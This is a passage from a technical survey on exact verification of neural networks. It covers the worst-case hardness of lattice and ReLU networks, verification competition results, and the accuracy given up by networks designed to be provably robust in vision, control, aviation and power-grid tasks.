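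The structure makes one kind of property, an upper limit c on the output, easy to verify however many inputs the network has. The output exceeds c exactly when every function in at least one group exceeds c. For each group, this condition is a list of linear inequalities, so solving M linear programs, one per group, proves or refutes the property.

The opposite claim, that the output never falls to c or below, is harder to verify. A counterexample needs at least one function at or below c in every group, just as a solution to a 3-SAT formula needs at least one true literal in every clause. Each clause therefore becomes a group, with x representing "not X" and 1 − x representing "X". Over inputs between 0 and 1, the output can fall to ⅓ exactly when the formula has a solution. Lattice networks are therefore also hard to verify in the worst case if the number of inputs can grow.

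Verification again takes polynomial time when the number of inputs is fixed. Ferlez and Shoukry prove this for general linear conditions on the output by cutting the input space with hyperplanes into regions on which the network is linear. It is enough to cut where two of the network's linear functions are equal. With 64 linear functions and two inputs, this gives up to 2,016 lines and about two million regions. For a simple limit c on the output, it is enough to cut where a function equals c, which gives at most 64 lines and 2,081 regions.

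*Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) presents a verifier specifically for lattice networks with limits on each output. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) applies the polynomial-time approach to linear systems controlled by a lattice network.

The competition includes a lattice benchmark to compare specialised with general methods, using networks from the *Fast BATLLNN* experiments. Each network has two inputs between −2 and 2, one output, and as many groups as linear functions, from 8 to 64 of each. Each query sets a random limit on the output. To suit general verifiers, the designer rewrote the networks as fully connected ones with 17,000 to 67 million parameters, many of them zero. At the largest size, the 64 linear functions have only 192 coefficients.

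| Tool, 2025 | Proofs (of 15) | Counterexamples (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 15 | 17 |
| NeuralSAT | 15 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 15 | 17 |
| CORA | 15 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 15 | 17 |
| nnenum | 1 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 17 |

SobolBox mainly samples inputs, so its "proofs" are not guaranteed to be correct. The other four perfect scores show that general verifiers can handle these networks without information about the lattice. Input splitting probably helped, since it works well in two dimensions. No specialised lattice verifier took part, so the results don't show how much time one would save. The random limits also favour counterexamples, which every tool found.

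### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness means that every verifier is probably slow on some networks of a given kind, but not that most networks of that kind are hard to verify, or even that the networks in the proofs are hard to verify at realistic sizes.

The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark tests the second point almost directly. Its designer generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have solutions, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. He turned each into a network with one hidden layer, much as in the construction above, but with a separate output that checks for half-true values. In the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 queries. PyRAT found solutions to all 50 satisfiable formulas but proved that only nine of the other 50 had none. nnenum solved 44 queries and NNV solved 18. The choice of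 verifier evidently mattered more here than whether the queries belonged to a hard class. However, random formulas of this size are easy for modern SAT solvers, and every verifier could still fail on much larger ones.

The narrow networks are further from anything a designer would deploy, because they depend on extreme precision. For a formula with 10 variables and 40 clauses, the detector's ramps are less than 10⁻¹⁴⁸² wide, while the smallest positive 64-bit floating-point number is about 10⁻³²⁴. A 64-bit input can hold only about 26 base-4 digits. If the single input is a 32-bit number, it has only about a billion possible values between 0 and 1, so a computer can run the network on all of them. This answers the query for the deployed program, but not for the function on the real numbers.

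Sälzer and Lange conclude that useful classes of networks with polynomial-time verification are unlikely to exist. Lattice networks with two or three inputs look like an exception, at least for small control tasks. Networks with a single hidden layer are hard to verify through width alone, so Bournez and colleagues go too far when they read their results on repeated networks as showing that the computation needed for certification grows with depth or the number of steps, and not with width. The theorems do show that narrow layers cannot guarantee efficient verification. A designer who wants that guarantee has to limit the number of unstable neurons, or the number of inputs and layers together.

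## What networks built for exact verification give up in accuracy

A designer who wants a provable network can lose accuracy in three ways. A smaller network may fit the data less well, a restricted set of layers may exclude the best design, and robust training gives up some ordinary accuracy in exchange for resistance to small input changes. Published figures often combine these losses. For example, the competition's vision transformers classify only about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. They have just 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and their designers also replaced layer normalisation and trained the networks for robustness.

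### Size and training on handwritten digits

Three digit classifiers from Tjeng and colleagues come close to separating the effect of size from the effect of training. All the figures are for pixel changes of up to 0.1 and come from the 2019 conference version of their paper:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable (mean) | Error on unperturbed images | Verified accuracy | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
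| Large, trained on LP-based bounds | 48,064 | 312 | 1.19% | 97.26% | 46.33 |
| Small, trained on LP-based bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 1.89% | 95.62% | 3.52 |
| Small, trained on attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 0.96% | 92.79% | 135.74 |

Of the two networks trained on LP-based bounds, the small one has a tenth as many ReLUs as the large one, an error rate 0.70 percentage points higher, and takes a thirteenth of the time to verify. The large one also has higher verified accuracy, so the only reason to prefer the small one here is that it needs less computing time.

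The two small networks show the effect of the training method. Training on attacks searches for a harmful change to each training image and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly. Training on LP-based bounds minimises an upper limit on the loss over all allowed changes, which favours tight bounds. Compared with training on attacks, it lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.93 points and made verification 39 times as fast. Because both methods aim at robustness, this difference measures only the accuracy lost by making robustness provable. To measure the full loss from robust training, the study would have needed a network with the same layout and ordinary training.

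The small network trained on attacks may be just as robust as the small network trained on bounds. The solver found counterexamples for 4.21% of the attack-trained network's images and ran out of time on another 3.00%, so that network is robust on between 92.79% and 95.79% of the images. The network trained on bounds is robust on exactly 95.62%. Training on bounds lost more accuracy and made robustness easier to prove, but it may not have made the network more robust.

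Neither comparison is perfectly controlled. The two networks trained on bounds come from different papers, and the large one has more layers as well as more filters. The network trained on attacks was also trained with an L1 penalty, which probably made it easier to verify.

For pixel changes of up to 0.3, network size hardly affected accuracy. The large network had an error of 11.16% and the small one 11.40%, although the large one took 19 times as long to verify. At that level, robust training accounted for nearly all of the lost accuracy.

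### Restricting the layers

All three digit classifiers consist of convolutions, dense layers and ReLUs, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by leaving out other layers. On CIFAR-10, the loss can be small. In 2014, Springenberg and colleagues replaced max pooling with strided convolutions in a network that was still almost 91% accurate. Binarised networks can lose much more, and some were about 14 points less accurate than ReLU networks with the same layout.

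Sometimes a restriction on layers requires a larger network instead of reducing accuracy. One of the competition's benchmarks, described by Kaulen and colleagues, uses networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original system arranges several small networks in a tree, where the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Verifiers handle this switch poorly or not at all, so the benchmark's designers trained a single larger network to replace the tree.

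In another benchmark, the restriction affects the model of the physical system. The task is to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable. The drone's equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, so the designers trained a shallow ReLU network to approximate them. This makes every nonlinearity in the query a ReLU, and the whole network has only 275 parameters. However, the proof applies to the approximated drone, and measuring the controller's performance on that drone won't detect a poor approximation.

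### A network for following a road

*Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team made its network smaller but kept layers that are hard to verify. The team's small robot car follows a road made of Lego plates. A camera points down at the track, the network estimates the x and y coordinates of the centre of the path, and software uses them to calculate the motor commands. The team collected and labelled 385 colour images of 224 × 224 pixels.

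To make verification feasible, they shrank the images to 112 × 112 pixels and converted them to grey. This reduced the number of inputs from 150,528 to 12,544. The network has the following layers:

| Layer | Output size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 convolution, ReLU | 112 × 112 | 10 |
| 2 × 2 max pooling | 56 × 56 | 0 |
| 3 × 3 convolution, ReLU | 56 × 56 | 10 |
| 2 × 2 max pooling | 28 × 28 | 0 |
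| Dense, ReLU | 256 | 200,960 |
| Dense, ReLU | 128 | 32,896 |
| Dense, tanh | 2 | 258 |

Bukhari and colleagues report a total of 234,136 parameters, though the layers add up to two fewer. That is small for an image network, but parameter count is a poor measure of how much computation verification takes. The two convolutional layers have only 20 parameters but 15,680 ReLUs, while the dense layers have 384 ReLUs. If the 3,920 max-pooling windows use the pairwise encoding, the network needs up to 27,824 binary variables before bounds remove any. With stride-2 convolutions and no pooling, it would need at most 4,304.

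Bukhari and colleagues trained one version of the network on the labelled images alone, and another on the same images with a penalty for when a small change to an image moved the predicted point too far. The penalty comes from differentiable logic, which translates a logical rule into a term of the training loss. It made predictions on attacked images more accurate and greatly increased the share of predictions that obeyed the rule. Bukhari and colleagues plot the prediction error during training but give no final figure. They also trained no network on the full-size colour images, so the loss of accuracy from the smaller input is unknown.

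They then tried to prove that changing every pixel by at most ε moves the predicted coordinates by at most δ. None of the tools managed it:

- α,β-CROWN needed modification, because the network predicts numbers instead of classes.
- ERAN, an incomplete verifier, returned "unknown" after about five seconds.
- Reluplex and a branch-and-bound tool rejected the network because it contained unsupported operations.
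- nnenum stopped with an error.

NNV did compute bounds on the predicted coordinates for one image:

| ε | Images only: x | Images only: y | With the rule: x | With the rule: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 to 107 | 19 to 97 | 8 to 107 | 15 to 97 |
| 0.01 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 | 1 to 112 |

With ε = 0.01, the bounds allow the centre of the path to be anywhere in the image. Bukhari and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to small changes, but loose bounds would give the same result for an insensitive network. The version trained with the rule has slightly wider bounds than the other. As with the digit classifier trained on attacks, better resistance to attacks did not make the network easier to verify.

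Bukhari and colleagues blame the max pooling and tanh layers for much of the difficulty. The tanh was avoidable because it is the network's last operation and always increases, so any limit on its output is equivalent to a limit on its input. For example, tanh(z) ≤ 0.5 exactly when z ≤ 0.549. A modeller can delete the tanh, convert the limits and verify the rest of the network without retraining or approximation. Replacing max pooling would have required retraining, but probably would not have reduced accuracy much. The project reduced image detail without measuring the value of that detail, but kept the max pooling and tanh layers, which prevented several tools from starting.

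### Aviation, power and control

An aviation benchmark in the 2025 competition uses only layers that verifiers support well. Its three networks, from Collins Aerospace, estimate a mechanical component's remaining useful life from sensor readings over time. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs, and use only convolutions, dense layers and ReLUs.

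The queries test what an engineer would want to know, namely whether small changes in the readings barely move the estimate, whether a steady shift moves it in the right direction, and whether readings within certain ranges give an estimate in an expected range. The robustness queries change only 2 to 16 inputs, by 5% to 40%, so the region has few dimensions even though the network has hundreds of inputs. This makes the queries easier without shrinking the network. The benchmark description doesn't include prediction errors, so it doesn't show whether other layers would have been more accurate.

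Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained networks to judge whether a small electricity grid would stay within its limits if any one of six lines failed. The four inputs were the outputs of two generators, one load and the output of a wind farm. A network with three hidden layers of 50 ReLUs classified 98.3% of 1,500 test cases correctly. The best result with the same 150 neurons in a single layer was 90.7%. Networks with fewer layers usually have tighter bounds, but here using one layer instead of three would have lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points.

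Removing weights was much cheaper. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set 80% of the weights to zero and retrained the network, which lowered accuracy by 0.5 points and cut the average solving time from 5.5 to 0.3 seconds. (The loss can be larger: Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, lost 3.2 points when they removed weights from networks that detect epileptic seizures.)

Accuracy also weights all errors equally. Of the 1,174 unsafe cases, the original network misclassified 11 as safe, and the sparse network misclassified 15. The counts are small enough that chance could explain the difference, but in a safety application, networks should be compared on these errors.

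ReLU networks can represent some controllers without losing accuracy. A model predictive controller repeatedly plans its next moves by solving an optimisation problem, then carries out the first move. This can be too slow for small onboard computers, so engineers train networks to imitate the controller. If the system and constraints are linear and the cost is quadratic, the ideal controller is a piecewise-linear function of the system's state. Sosnin and Tsay (2024), in *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening*, note that a ReLU network can represent this function exactly, and that the theoretical minimum for an accurate approximation is typically under 100 neurons for low-dimensional systems.

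A trained network may still differ from the ideal controller, but a designer can calculate the largest difference. To do this, the designer puts the network and the ideal controller's optimality conditions into one mixed-integer program and maximises the distance between the two controllers' outputs. If that distance is within the disturbance that a robust controller is known to tolerate, the system remains stable. This proven limit on the accuracy loss is more useful than an average over test cases.

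### Image classifiers in 2026

Most research on provably robust image classifiers still uses a seven-layer convolutional network called CNN7. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for instance, uses it with α,β-CROWN as the complete verifier.

The most thorough comparison of training methods for this network comes from Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. The basic method, IBP, minimises a worst-case loss computed with interval arithmetic. SABR applies interval arithmetic to a smaller box around the result of an attack. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average:

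α · (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack)

A larger α favours verified accuracy, usually at the expense of ordinary accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched over α and many other settings, then ran α,β-CROWN on the most promising networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image (300 for digits). These are some of their best results:

| Images and largest pixel change | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy |
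|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 98.52% | 94.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 39.75% | 30.67% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 42.10% | 27.42% |

Unrestricted networks do much better on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The strided network from 2014 reached almost 91% accuracy. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) proves that an ordinary ResNet-50 has an accuracy of at least 87.6% on new images, although it proves nothing about robustness. Networks verified for changes of 2/255 are 9 to 11 points less accurate than the 2014 network, and those verified for changes of 8/255 are 35 to 40 points less accurate. The choice of layers can't explain much of this, because the 2014 network also relied on convolutions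 and ReLUs. Separating the effects of network size and robust training would require figures for a CNN7 with ordinary training, but the much larger loss at 8/255 points to training.

Robust training sacrifices considerably less accuracy than it did in 2019. The small digit classifier that Tjeng and colleagues verified for changes of 0.3 had 88.6% ordinary accuracy and 74.2% verified accuracy, compared with 98.5% and 94.0% now. A larger network probably explains little of this gain, since using ten times as many ReLUs raised ordinary accuracy by only 0.24 points in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 with changes of 2/255, their network reached 60.9% ordinary accuracy and 49.8% verified accuracy.

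Exact verification helps most when the changes to the image are small. For one published MTL-IBP network with an ordinary accuracy of 80.11%, bound propagation alone verified 51.35% of the images at 2/255, and a complete verifier raised this to 63.24%. A designer who can run the complete verifier doesn't have to train the network as hard for tight bounds. For another network at 8/255, the complete verifier raised the share of verified images only from 34.64% to 35.44%.

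Other approaches may do better than the networks in the table. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) reports that training a network to imitate one that resists attacks brings further gains at 2/255 but requires more computation. It also describes Lipschitz-based methods, which limit how fast a network's output can change, as the undisputed state of the art at 8/255.

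The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos chose the training settings on the test images, as is customary in the field. When they chose the settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were worse at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255. The figures in older papers are too low because the settings were poorly chosen, so part of the loss of accuracy attributed to robust training came from poor tuning. For CROWN-IBP, which combines interval arithmetic with CROWN, a better search for settings raised ordinary accuracy from 71.5% to 76.8% and verified accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%.

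### Different layouts with the same training methods

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos also varied the network layout, which comes closest to measuring what architecture contributes under certified training. They repeated the search on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with five- and nine-layer networks and with wider and narrower versions of CNN7. Mao, Müller and colleagues had earlier found the wide CNN7 to be the best.

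The wide version was very strong across the range of trade-offs, but not always the best. With SABR, the standard CNN7 supplied more than half of the networks that no other network beat on both measures, especially those with high verified accuracy. A five-layer network was also among these for MTL-IBP and for CROWN-IBP. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos name no nine-layer network among the best.

This fits the earlier finding that interval bounds grow with depth, since all these training methods use interval arithmetic. Networks with certified training do not seem to gain accuracy from being much deeper, the way ordinary image networks do. But the experiment was preliminary, and its limit of 300 seconds per image may have favoured smaller networks.

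### Low-dimensional tasks and general-purpose models

Researchers disagree about whether the restrictions are a minor inconvenience or rule out any competitive model. For tasks with few inputs, the evidence supports the first view. Small ReLU networks can match some controllers exactly, the power-grid network was 98.3% accurate, and the ACAS Xu designers could divide their task among 45 small networks. But there are few measurements, and the newer benchmarks rarely report how well their networks perform the task. The grid network had only four inputs, and the result about controllers assumes a linear system.

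On CIFAR-10, image classifiers trained to be provably resistant to small changes in all of an image's pixels are far less accurate than ordinary ones. Size alone is not the obstacle to verification, since complete verifiers handle residual networks with up to 3.8 million parameters and have settled queries about the much larger VGG-16. However, some of those VGG-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, and proving resistance to small changes in all the pixels is much harder.

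Language models are even harder to verify exactly. The competition's sentence classifier has about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs, while widely used language models have billions of parameters. They also depend on attention and normalisation layers that have no exact MILP encoding. Restricting them to small ReLU networks would remove most of their usefulness.

The taxiing benchmark offers a compromise for systems that use a camera. Its designers placed an image generator in front of the controller, which takes images as input. The generator produces a runway image from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two values that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier then searches over four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the controller can stay unchanged. The proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so this approach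 gives up coverage of real camera images instead of accuracy.
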